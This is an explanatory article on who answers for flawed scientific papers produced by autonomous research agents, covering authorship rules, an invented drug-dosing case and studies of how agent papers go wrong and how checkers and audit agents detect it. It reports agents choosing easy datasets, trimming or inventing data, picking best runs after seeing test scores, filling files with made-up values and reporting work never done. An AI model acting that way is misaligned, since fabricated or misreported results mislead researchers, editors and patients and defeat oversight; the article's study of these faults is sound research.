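# Who Is Accountable When an Autonomous Agent Produces a Flawed Scientific Paper

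## What does it mean to be accountable for a paper that an agent produced?

A research agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out several stages of a scientific project by itself, such as choosing the question, running the experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. Its operator is the person or group that sets it to work and decides what happens to its output. Some papers that agents produce are wrong, report results that no experiment yielded, or use other people's methods without credit. Whoever is accountable for an agent's paper must explain it and, if it is flawed, correct it and bear the penalty or the cost.

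Scientific publishing has long assumed that the people who sign a paper did the work or at least watched others do it, and it has mostly relied on that assumption to decide who should answer for a mistake. An agent weakens the assumption, because a person can now sign a paper whose analysis no human has performed or even read.

### What a research agent does

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ran psychology experiments with human participants from start to finish. Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, built the agent, which produced three manuscripts on visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery, all using data from the same 288 online participants.

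The agent's work passes through nine stages. It searches the literature for open questions, generates ideas and ranks them. It writes an experimental protocol, calculates how many participants the study needs, and records its hypotheses before collecting data. It then sets up the experiment on an online recruitment platform. Once the data arrive, it writes and runs the code that cleans and analyses them. This took about eight and a half hours per study and produced about 7,700 lines of code. The agent uses the results to decide whether the question needs another experiment. It then draws the figures, drafts the text with references checked against a registry of published works, sends the draft to a set of reviewing agents, and assembles the final document. Each study took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

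Other agents work entirely in software. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which does the same work for machine-learning research, where the experiments are programs. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

People still did a good deal in the Brisbane study. They decided which memory tasks and questionnaires the system could use, obtained approval from an ethics committee, checked the settings and launched the experiment by hand. Two experimenters monitored data collection. Afterwards the team picked the best versions of the figures and re-ran the analysis code to confirm that it gave the numbers in the manuscripts. The system would have delivered the same three manuscripts without that last check. Expert readers still found mistakes, including a manuscript that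 gave different numbers of participants in different sections.

### Three ways of using AI in a paper

The mildest use of an AI system is to correct the grammar or tidy the references in a paper the researcher has written, but even that can go badly. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), report that the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 because its two authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn database numbers into formatted references and had not checked the results. Searches of public databases failed to find most of the dozen or so works on the list. There was no doubt that the two authors should have checked the references.

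A researcher may also direct an agent to do part of the work, such as searching the literature or writing the code for one analysis. Checking the work then takes more effort, but the researcher set the task, knows the inputs, and has some idea of what the output should be.

In the remaining case the agent does nearly everything. A person supplies a goal and receives a manuscript.

These cases roughly match the rungs of tool, analyst and scientist in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026). Other classifications are finer. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses five levels, L0 to L4. At L0 the AI only assists, at L2 it completes one bounded stage alone, at L3 it chains the stages from idea to report, and at L4 its results shape its own next step. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) classify agents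 by human control instead. They place present agents at a stage of considerable autonomy under human supervision, and add that some systems could probably work with almost no supervision, though with significant limitations, if people let them.

That qualification matters for accountability because the level of autonomy describes how a system is used rather than the system itself. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, the journal version of the Brisbane study (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026), describes some users who delegate single tasks and others who commission a complete investigation, all with the same software. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) accordingly wants evaluators to judge a system's autonomy by the human interventions they can observe rather than by its marketing. An investigator therefore learns rather little from knowing which agent a laboratory bought,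 and has to find out what people did on the particular paper.

### Who could answer for it

As humans do less of the work in a paper, more parties tend to be involved. King lists eleven kinds of actor in AI-assisted discovery, from the company that trained the underlying model to the regulator. Seven parties cover most of what matters for a published paper. The developer is the company or group that built the agent or the model inside it. The corresponding author deals with the journal before publication and answers questions afterwards. Much of what anyone can learn about the paper comes from the run log, which records what the agent did, including its code, failed attempts and intermediate results.

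| Party | What it usually knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions it gave, and as much of the output as it read | Whether to run the agent, how often, and what to submit |
| Corresponding author | What colleagues report, and the run log if they open it | Submission, and replies to editors and readers |
| Co-authors | Their own part of the work | Whether their names go on the paper |
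| Institution | Its rules, and the tools it has approved | Training, supervision and discipline |
| Funder | The proposal and the progress reports | The money and its conditions |
| Publisher | The manuscript and the authors' declarations | Acceptance, correction and retraction |
| Developer | How the agent tends to fail, across many customers | The agent's design, its warnings and what it logs |

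Nobody in the table has both full knowledge and full control. King points out that a developer may know of a systematic weakness that no user can see, but the developer doesn't control what a user submits. The publisher decides whether the paper appears, but has only the text to judge it by. The operator could in principle read the full record, but each of the Brisbane studies involved more than 50 agents and some 32 million tokens, the word-fragments that language models process. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, judge that the records of complex agents are too long for human review. The developer can also be several companies. Explore Science built the Brisbane system using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Google.

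King thinks it too simple to blame whoever pressed the last button. He argues that responsibility should depend on control over the action, knowledge of the risk (or a reasonable chance to foresee it), the capacity to prevent the harm, and each actor's formal duties. These criteria are sensible, but they can apply to different people. For example, the developer may have known of the risk, while the operator could have stopped the agent and the corresponding author had signed the form. King proposes a "responsibility map", in which the institution specifies, before the agent runs, who authorises the work, who can suspend it, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates failures and who is legally accountable. Without such a map, people have to settle these matters after the damage, when each has a reason to blame someone else.

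### Four duties under one word

Part of the difficulty is that "accountable" covers several duties, and they call for different things.

Someone has to know the work well enough to explain how a number was produced, share the data and code, and help others repeat the analysis. Asking the agent to explain is a poor substitute because, as Lotz and Wenzel note, a model's explanations do not reliably reflect how it reached its output.

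Correcting the record requires standing with the journal. Authors can ask for a correction or retraction, and an editor can issue one. A developer that discovers a fault in its agent can warn its customers but cannot withdraw their papers.

Only someone with something to lose can be penalised. King observes that an AI system cannot be dismissed, lose a professional licence, go to prison or suffer in its reputation. Penalties therefore fall on people or the institutions that employ them, and the employer or funder often imposes them.

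Compensating those harmed requires both money and a legal duty to pay. A junior researcher may be the most at fault and the least able to pay. A university or a software company has more money but may have had little to do with the mistake.

In a Hong Kong case that 李 and 梅 also recount, the duties fell to different people. In December 2025 a journal retracted a paper on fertility in the city because AI had invented some of its references. The corresponding author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, asked for the retraction and gave up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. The first author, a doctoral student, faced the university's disciplinary procedure.

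### An invented case

The following invented case involves all four duties. A postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate) works in a US university laboratory with federal health funding. The postdoc runs a commercial research agent that produces 30 manuscripts in three months. At the Brisbane system's rates, that would take about three weeks of computing and cost about $3,400, excluding any payments to participants.

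One of the 30 papers presents a method for predicting drug doses. Three things are wrong with it:

- The agent never computed the main results table. The numbers look plausible, but no analysis produced them.
- The headline figure is the best of 20 runs. Such runs differ partly by chance, so the best one flatters the method.
- The method itself comes from another paper, which the manuscript does not cite.

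The postdoc skimmed the manuscript before submission. The principal investigator, who heads the laboratory, signed as corresponding author without opening the run log. A third author only corrected the language. After publication, a start-up relied on the result and lost money, and a patient received the wrong dose.

### Why "the humans are responsible" settles little

Almost everyone who writes about research agents agrees that people must answer for what the agents produce, but they name different people. Under the norms in *AI and authorship*, human authors are solely accountable for everything they submit, which in the invented case means the postdoc, the principal investigator and the colleague who fixed the language. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) assigns full accountability to researchers, their institutions and their funders together, which adds the university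 and a federal agency. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects responsibility to rest, at least at first, with the individual, group or company that created the system. That would be the agent's developer, whom the authorship norms leave out.

The answer can differ even within a single document. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a text from German physicists who study the universe and matter, says that a team shares accountability for its results, that each member is responsible for their own contribution, and that one responsible person is legally liable for the use of AI tools. These positions are compatible if each concerns a different duty. If they all answer the same question, they imply that the dosing paper's third author both is and is not accountable for the fabricated table.

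Resnik and colleagues spell out the duties more fully than most. They argue that after publication, scientists who use agents must answer questions from colleagues and the public, share data and code, correct the record and respond to allegations of misconduct, and that they may also face legal liability. But they hold "the human scientist", in the singular, responsible for an agent's fabrication or plagiarism. They also consider the objection that principal investigators do not usually carry the full blame for their staff's misdeeds. They reply that an agent is not a moral agent and cannot take the blame, so unless a human does, nobody will. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes the same danger as a "responsibility gap". This reply establishes that some human must answer for the dosing paper, but it doesn't help us choose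 between the postdoc, who ran the agent, and the principal investigator, who vouched for the result.

A usable assignment of responsibility has to be more specific. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of how researchers write about AI in higher education, offers a test that also works well here. A claim of responsibility should name the actor, the matter at stake, the action required, the standard that applies, the audience to whom the actor owes an account, and the consequence of failure. "Human authors are accountable for all content" names little more than a class of actors and a very broad matter. A rule that met the test might require the corresponding author to confirm from the run log, before submission, that code produced every number in the main table, to show the editor this evidence on request, and to accept a retraction and a report to the university if the confirmation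 turns out to be false.

Some proposals move in this direction. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls for standards that specify which human must verify each contribution by an AI system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks for a record of which human or AI system took each action and why. Both would make the dosing paper much easier to explain and correct, but they give less guidance on who should lose a grant over it or compensate the patient.

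Naming a person is also of limited use if that person has no real way to check the work. Wehr and colleagues accept that identifiable human authors must answer for any submission, and they ask publishers to separate "meaningful human accountability from superficial human attestation". Lotz and Wenzel hold that researchers remain responsible for their results, but also that only people who are able to check can bear responsibility. Those two claims are hard to reconcile when the run log is long and tangled. What one can fairly demand of the principal investigator depends in part on what an hour with the log would have revealed. The log should contain the 19 discarded runs and no code that produces the main table, but someone would find the copied method only by comparing the manuscript with a paper that it never mentions.

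## How do agents' papers go wrong, and can a supervisor see it?

A checker's chance of finding a flaw in an agent's paper depends on the kind of flaw and on whether the checker looks at anything besides the manuscript. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where experiments are programs and a tester can set a trap and watch what the agent does.

### Four faults, each provoked on purpose

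*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) set such traps for two open-source systems. Agent Laboratory takes a researcher's idea through literature review, experiments and report. The AI Scientist v2 is the version of The AI Scientist that got a manuscript through workshop review.

The team invented a task so that it could not have been in the underlying language models' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for example, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether it is labelled "accept" or "reject". The agent must write a program that learns the rule from examples. As usual in machine learning, the program trains on one set of examples, the agent tunes it on a second (the validation set), and a third (the test set) should not be used until the final measurement.

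An agent can make its method look better by choosing easy data. To test for this, the team offered agents 20 datasets of rising difficulty, with random names to hide the order, and asked them to choose four. The list included the best accuracy so far on each dataset, which indicated how hard it was. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers. When the team removed the accuracies, that share fell to 18%, about what chance would give. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty, and in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

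The second trap tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. The team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that without leakage a program should not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system leaked test data in its 20 runs. But in five runs The AI Scientist v2 cut down the supplied data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

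To test how agents choose a metric, the team defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one looked worse than the other. A cheating agent would report only the better one. Agent Laboratory instead chose by the order in which its instructions listed the measures. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even in the ten where the other looked better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, such as the training loss.

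The last fault is selecting the best result after the fact, as the agent did in the invented dosing paper. The team took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and then reversed only the test scores. A sound selection step would have kept choosing the candidate with the best training and validation results. Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it, while its selection of the worst candidate rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the best candidate and from 1% to 10% for the worst. In both systems, the selection step has access to the test scores, so the fault is in the design and may affect any paper they produce.

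Shah presented these results at the World Conference on Research Integrity in May 2026. The misbehaviour took "a lot of sleuthing" to track down, according to a news summary by Library Learning Space (2026).

### What the paper hides

Luo and colleagues also measured how often a checker noticed each fault. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The checker judged each project from the paper alone, and then from the paper with the run log and code. The checker was a language model with written instructions on what to look for, so the results do not directly measure how often human reviewers would notice the faults.

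The checker was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the log and code. It caught 32% of the cases of after-the-fact selection with the paper alone and 67% with the full record. With the full record, it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If ten of the postdoc's 30 manuscripts had faults of the kinds tested, such a checker would catch about eight and also flag six of the other 20. The team planted many of the leakage and metric cases by hand, so the rates for naturally occurring faults could differ.

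There is less evidence on how well people find these errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's work and asked eight researchers to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four could also question an audit agent, a second AI system that searches the first one's complete record. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high in the second group. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few people, and the team was testing its own product. Still, the first group did poorly even though it had the code, which suggests that a supervisor needs help using the record as well as access to it.

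### The manuscript that passed peer review

The AI Scientist's accepted manuscript shows what human reviewers miss in practice. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes submitting three manuscripts to a workshop on negative results. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The accepted paper, on a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways, scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it as planned.

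The developers then went through the paper themselves. One figure's caption described the results incorrectly. Another figure showed one model clearly beating a second, which contradicted the text. The paper left out the standard reference for the type of network it used and did not make clear which part of the network the penalty acted on. In the code, the developers found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously undermine the results.

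Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap, the caption or the contradicted claim. One reviewer described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, the misreading that the developers had feared. The overlap had also got through the team's own screening. Lu and colleagues say they chose the three submissions partly because the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. They add that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. Stricter reviewers might therefore have caught more, but they would still have needed the code to find the overlap.

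### Copied methods

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists to examine 50 research documents written by language models, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Ten of the documents were papers by the first AI Scientist and the rest were research proposals.

Twelve of the 50 (24%) had copied a method outright or borrowed most of it without credit, and source authors confirmed each case. Three of the 12 were AI Scientist papers. Another six suspected cases remained unconfirmed because the source authors could not be reached. The instructions may have encouraged overreporting, and source authors lowered the score substantially in four cases, but the 24% figure already accounts for that.

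The copying was in the ideas rather than the wording. One proposal renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" and otherwise followed a published method step by step. Experts rating novelty in an earlier study had not noticed the copying, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, found none of the sources. In a separate test on deliberately copied proposals, language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given both texts, but only 51% to 69% when they had to search for the source. A principal investigator who knew the field well might have recognised the method in the dosing paper, but software probably would not have.

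### Stronger agents

Those experiments used models that are now old. Tutorials such as *AI Scientist v2* still repeat an even older result from early 2025, when Beel and colleagues found that 42% of experiments failed because of coding errors. That figure describes the first AI Scientist and is out of date. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents working on the topics of two unpublished papers handled all the engineering. This makes supervision harder in one respect, because a supervisor is much more likely to overlook a false claim in a finished paper than a crashed experiment.

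Some false claims begin as failed runs. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce published physics, describes agents that write plausible simulation code, hit an error, and fill the output file with fixed values or a hand-fitted curve instead of finding the cause. The file has the right format, so the fabrication is hard to spot from the final files. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) likewise describes agents that generate placeholder data after a failure and report the analysis as a success. The dosing paper's main table could have arisen this way.

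*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and set the conditions that a good result must meet. The agents knew the conditions in advance, including that every number must trace to a log. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they reported work that nobody had done, did not match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the record.

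GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6-Astra was also the automated judge, so it graded its own papers. A paper failed if it missed a single item, so the 84% failure rate covers lapses that vary widely in seriousness. Even so, an operator who picks the best agent on this test should expect about one paper in four to contain something that its own record does not support.

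Current agents are evidently also capable of honest reporting, although a supervisor cannot assume it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that a check of the code and raw model calls from both projects found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected them to cherry-pick. Both papers were weak, and two projects are too few to establish how often agents report honestly. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims.

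### Reading, opening the log, redoing the work

The flaws fall into three groups according to what a checker must do to find them. The times below are rough estimates. The reading time is a guess, and the others draw on figures from the studies.

| Check | Flaws it can reveal | Time for one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | Invented references, text that contradicts a figure, inconsistent participant numbers, missing statistical tests | 2 to 4 hours for a specialist |
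| Opening the log and code | Results that no code produced, discarded runs, invented or trimmed data, overlapping training and test data | About half an hour for an AI checker; several days for a person who reads all the code |
| Redoing the work | Copied methods, results that depended on luck, subtle errors in the analysis | Hours of computing for a software study; months for some laboratory work |

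Reading a paper can reveal more than careless references. *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (roughly, "AI as a research partner: are you really at ease?"; 苏, 2026) quotes a researcher who had looked through nearly all of some 200 AI-generated economics papers from a Zurich team. According to the researcher, the papers often omitted standard checks on the statistical method or included them only in form, which any trained reader could see.

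Lee and colleagues' AI judge took 63 hours to assess 135 papers with their code and logs, or 28 minutes each. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than three working days to read the 7,700 lines of analysis code in each Brisbane study. Reading all 32 million tokens that the agents processed would take about 1,600 hours at normal reading speed, though much of that text is repetition. A sensible supervisor would start with the headline numbers and trace each one back to the code.

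Good records shorten that search. The agents in Maier's account kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Such a ledger would quickly expose a table with no file behind it, but not a file that the agent had filled with invented values, as in *PRBench*. The checker must also confirm that the code computes the values in the file. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that automates this by comparing a paper's claims with the code and then running the code.

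The easiest way to redo the work is to rerun the existing code. Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University whom 苏 interviewed, requires her agents to deliver complete code with every study. A researcher must then run it on the raw data and confirm that the results match the report. This check would have exposed the dosing paper's main table. Someone would have to repeat the runs with new random settings to find out whether the headline figure was luck. A completely new attempt takes longer; the agents in Lee and colleagues' test took about 14 hours per paper. Someone would have to redo the literature search to find the copied method.

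Mathematical proofs can be checked much faster. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds, whereas simulating a material takes hours and trying to make it can take months. Computer checking removes errors of logic from a proof, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the work gives proper credit. A proof assistant cannot certify a prediction about drug doses, because the prediction depends on data.

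### Supervisors of students miss things too

A principal investigator might reasonably reply that nobody checks a doctoral student's work this closely. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (roughly, "AI audits a century of papers: 99.2% of top papers have problems"), reports an audit of the talks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. AI agents could reproduce more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and more than 80% in only eight. One paper contained a table that no script in its released code could generate. Many failures had innocent causes, such as missing files or outdated software, so these figures do not measure fabrication. They do show that papers with human authors are often published without anyone having rerun the work.

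It would therefore be unfair to demand that the principal investigator catch every flaw in an agent's paper. But a student's supervisor usually sees half-finished results over months and can ask where a number came from. The principal investigator in the dosing case saw none of the intermediate work, and the laboratory was producing ten manuscripts a month. Unlike most students, however, an agent can keep a run log of every failed attempt, and searching the log takes far less time than repeating the study.

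## Why can the agent not be the author, and who then qualifies?

The agent did most of the work on the dosing paper, but almost no journal would list it as an author. The rules that exclude it also determine which people can be authors, and under a strict reading, none of the three people who signed the paper qualifies.

### The criteria

Many journals follow the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four:

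1. make a substantial contribution to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for the whole work, by making sure that any question about its accuracy or integrity is properly investigated and resolved.

Authors should also know which colleague is responsible for each part they did not do themselves, and trust that colleague's work. Fundraising, general supervision of the group or language editing alone merits an acknowledgment, not authorship.

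ICMJE has excluded chatbots from authorship since 2023, and in January 2026 it added a separate Section V on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* repeats the ban and makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce. It also requires them to cite the right sources, rule out plagiarism and disclose which tool they used and why. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. The January revision also says that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis (ICMJE 2026, annotated text).

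The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, also rules out AI authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work (COPE, 2023). It holds human authors fully responsible for every part of a manuscript, including what an AI tool produced. Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, does not accept AI systems as authors either. Resnik and Hosseini (2025) recount in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, at first went further and argued that researchers should not use AI systems to prepare manuscripts at all. Most journals now allow researchers to use AI but require them to disclose it.

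### Must every author be able to answer for the work?

The ban on AI authorship rests on the argument that an author must answer for the work, which an AI system cannot do.

Resnik and colleagues defend the claim about AI on moral grounds. In their account, people are morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it, and are moral agents, meaning they understand their duties and have their own motive to fulfil them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but does not deserve the blame, which may belong to the parent who should have been watching. Resnik and colleagues put research agents in the child's position because they see too little evidence that such systems have the consciousness, self-awareness or moral emotions that moral agency seems to need. They admit that the question is controversial and that some philosophers, who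 require less for moral agency, grant current systems a degree of it.

The ban can be justified without answering that question. COPE also argues that an AI system cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity. An agent may well answer a technical question about the dosing paper better than a postdoc who never read the code, but it has no standing to ask for a retraction and loses nothing if the paper is wrong. COPE's claim looks sound for now, though legislators could change part of this by giving AI systems legal status, as companies already have.

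The claim that every author must answer for the work is much easier to attack. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many human authors could not do this. A large medical study may depend on a data analyst who barely understands the hypothesis, and on doctors at one hospital who cannot judge the work at another. Often nobody can vouch for the whole. Levy thinks ICMJE's fourth criterion fails on either of two readings. If it requires the ability to answer for the accuracy of every part, it disqualifies a great many people whom medical journals, including some of ICMJE's own members, now credit as authors. If it requires only the ability to arrange an investigation, a research coordinator who took no part in the science could meet it.

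Authors who die before publication raise a similar difficulty. They cannot approve the final version or reply to a reader, and ICMJE's criteria make no exception for them, yet journals print their names.

Neither example gives much support for counting the agent as an author. In a large study, each part of the work normally has someone who did it and can explain it. A dead author could once have explained their part, and living colleagues can usually take it over. But no person has ever been able to explain the main table of the dosing paper. Levy's mildest proposal would hold authors accountable only for their own contributions, and Levy accepts that even this would exclude AI systems.

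Still, the examples show that the premise is too broad. A journal needs some living person to answer for each part of a paper, and it could have that with an AI system on the list of authors. Resnik and colleagues discuss an approach, which they associate with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that would let AI systems appear as authors while humans remained answerable. They reply that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce and are worth keeping anyway, but this does not quite address the proposal. The better reason for the ban is practical. Readers, editors and investigators use the list of authors to find out whom to ask. Including an AI system that cannot reply makes the list less useful and gives the human authors something to blame.

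### A paper with no qualifying author

Since the agent is excluded, any author must be a person, but the people involved may not qualify either. An operator who typed a prompt and forwarded the result has arguably made no substantial contribution and has certainly not drafted the paper or reviewed it critically. The table applies the criteria to the dosing paper, assuming that everyone who signed it also approved the final version.

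| | Substantial contribution | Drafting or critical review | Final approval | Agreement to be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Did the work | Wrote the draft | Cannot give it | Cannot give it |
| Postdoc | Doubtful: ran the agent | No: skimmed the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Principal investigator | No: general supervision | No sign of any | Yes | Yes |
| Third author | No | No: corrected the language | Yes | Yes |

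ICMJE requires each author to meet all four criteria. The agent did the work described in the first two, and the people fulfilled the last two by approving the manuscript and agreeing to be accountable for it. Those two steps take a minute, and the principal investigator completed both without opening the run log.

The postdoc has the best claim to authorship of the three. If the postdoc's instructions specified the patient data, the methods to compare and the measure of success, that was a contribution to the design, and a proper critical reading would have met most of what else authorship requires. An instruction as vague as "Find a better way to predict drug doses" would be a thin contribution. Thirty manuscripts in three months left the postdoc about two working days for each, which is enough to read a draft carefully and check where its main numbers came from, but leaves little time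 to help design the study.

Many heads of laboratories have signed papers on this basis, and the principal investigator could cite them in defence, but ICMJE's criteria exclude them too. In an ordinary laboratory, though, the postdoc would have done the experiments and written the paper, so the paper would have had at least one proper author.

A little more involvement would have been enough to qualify as an author. Wehr and colleagues in Brisbane monitored the data collection and re-ran the analysis, so they could reasonably say that they helped to acquire and analyse the data, even though their agent did nearly all of the writing and coding.

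The dosing paper has no qualifying author, but this may go unnoticed. ICMJE lets the authors decide who meets its criteria and refers disagreements to their institution rather than the editor. All three people want their names on the paper, so there is no disagreement to refer. The new rule on data access gives an editor a better chance of finding the problem, because the editor may ask which authors took part in the analysis, and a truthful answer would be that none did.

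People who fail the authorship criteria can still be responsible for a paper, because ICMJE separately holds "humans" responsible for any submission that involved AI. It does not specify which humans are responsible when none qualifies as an author.

Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem and would solve it by requiring people to contribute more from the beginning. If an agent has already finished the work, they would sometimes let a person add something of value afterwards, such as an audit of the data or analysis, a different interpretation, or a repeat of the experiment. They consider this second best. It would have worked fairly well for the dosing paper, because the audit that gave the postdoc a claim to authorship would also have revealed that no code produced the main table.

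### Naming the AI system anyway

A few venues do accept AI systems as authors. Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised in October 2025, required an AI system as first author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide how much of the work AI did, which makes it hard to study what AI does well or badly.

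*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. Authors had to estimate the human and AI shares of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. About 23% of submissions credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage, compared with 15% of accepted papers.

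No particular person had to answer for the papers submitted to Agents4Science. The rules allowed people to advise the AI system and asked them to document what they did, but papers with no human input were also welcome. The organisers expected mistakes and invited the community to point them out, since all submissions and reviews were public. In about 56% of submissions, an automated search found no match for at least one reference. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check references carefully, but the conference had treated human co-authors as optional.

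This is defensible for an experiment meant to study errors, and the organisers describe the setting as low-risk. It would be a poor model for a paper on drug doses, because a doctor who doubted the result might have nobody to write to.

Readers also could not reliably tell who had done the work when an AI system was listed first. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noticed that in some accepted papers, AI had only helped design experiments and check grammar.

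CAISc, a similar conference held in July 2026, asked for more. Its *Call For Papers* (2026) requires one checklist of where people intervened and another on responsibility and reproducibility. Authors must also return copyright forms, which by COPE's reasoning an AI system cannot do, so a person has to come forward. But someone who had checked nothing could still complete the responsibility checklist, which asks authors to acknowledge their accountability.

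### Who words a claim and who stands behind it

O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, exclude AI systems from authorship by dividing the author's role. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who utters words, the person who composed them, and the person whose position they express. For example, a politician who reads out a speechwriter's text still has to answer for it. O'Driscoll and McGreal call whoever composes the text the "designer" and whoever takes responsibility for it the "principal". An AI system can do much of the designer's work, but the principal must be human. They also regard the publisher as an additional principal, accountable for sound peer review and editorial procedure but not primarily for whether the claims are true.

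The distinction suits a researcher who has a finding and needs help expressing it. It fits an agent's paper less well. A politician normally has a policy before the speechwriter begins, but the postdoc had no result until the agent supplied one. O'Driscoll and McGreal tell authors to engage critically with what AI produces, but in their scheme authors affirm their role as principals by submitting the paper. The principal investigator therefore becomes accountable by signing, even if no one has looked at the evidence.

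In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock (2024) makes the more demanding proposal that being an author is less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. A person could then sign a paper that an agent had written, but only after examining the evidence. The principal investigator could not honestly have signed on that basis.

### Recording what the agent did

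Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who use agents have a duty to oversee the agent, disclose what it did, and answer for the research after publication. Overseeing it means staying involved throughout and treating the agent like a graduate student or postdoc, who will make mistakes and need criticism. The disclosure should give the system's name and version and its exact contribution, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. They anticipate the objection that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, and reply that scientists should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency.

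By this standard, the postdoc had taken on about 30 students in three months and supervised none of them. Readers could not have learned this from the disclosure, which covers the agent's work but not its supervision.

The CRediT-AI scheme has a similar limit. Many journals already print a statement of what each author did, based on CRediT, a standard list of roles such as methodology and writing the original draft. Braun's *Nature* essay *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?* (2026) extends the idea to AI. Researchers would specify where AI had shaped each human contribution but would remain responsible for the scientific claims, according to *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, published by Braun's institute in Vienna, IHS.

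If the dosing paper had carried an honest statement of this kind, the editor would have known that an agent had shaped the design, the analysis and the text, and might have asked who checked the table. But the statement would not have shown whether anyone had checked the work, because the same entries could appear on a paper whose authors had rerun every line of code.

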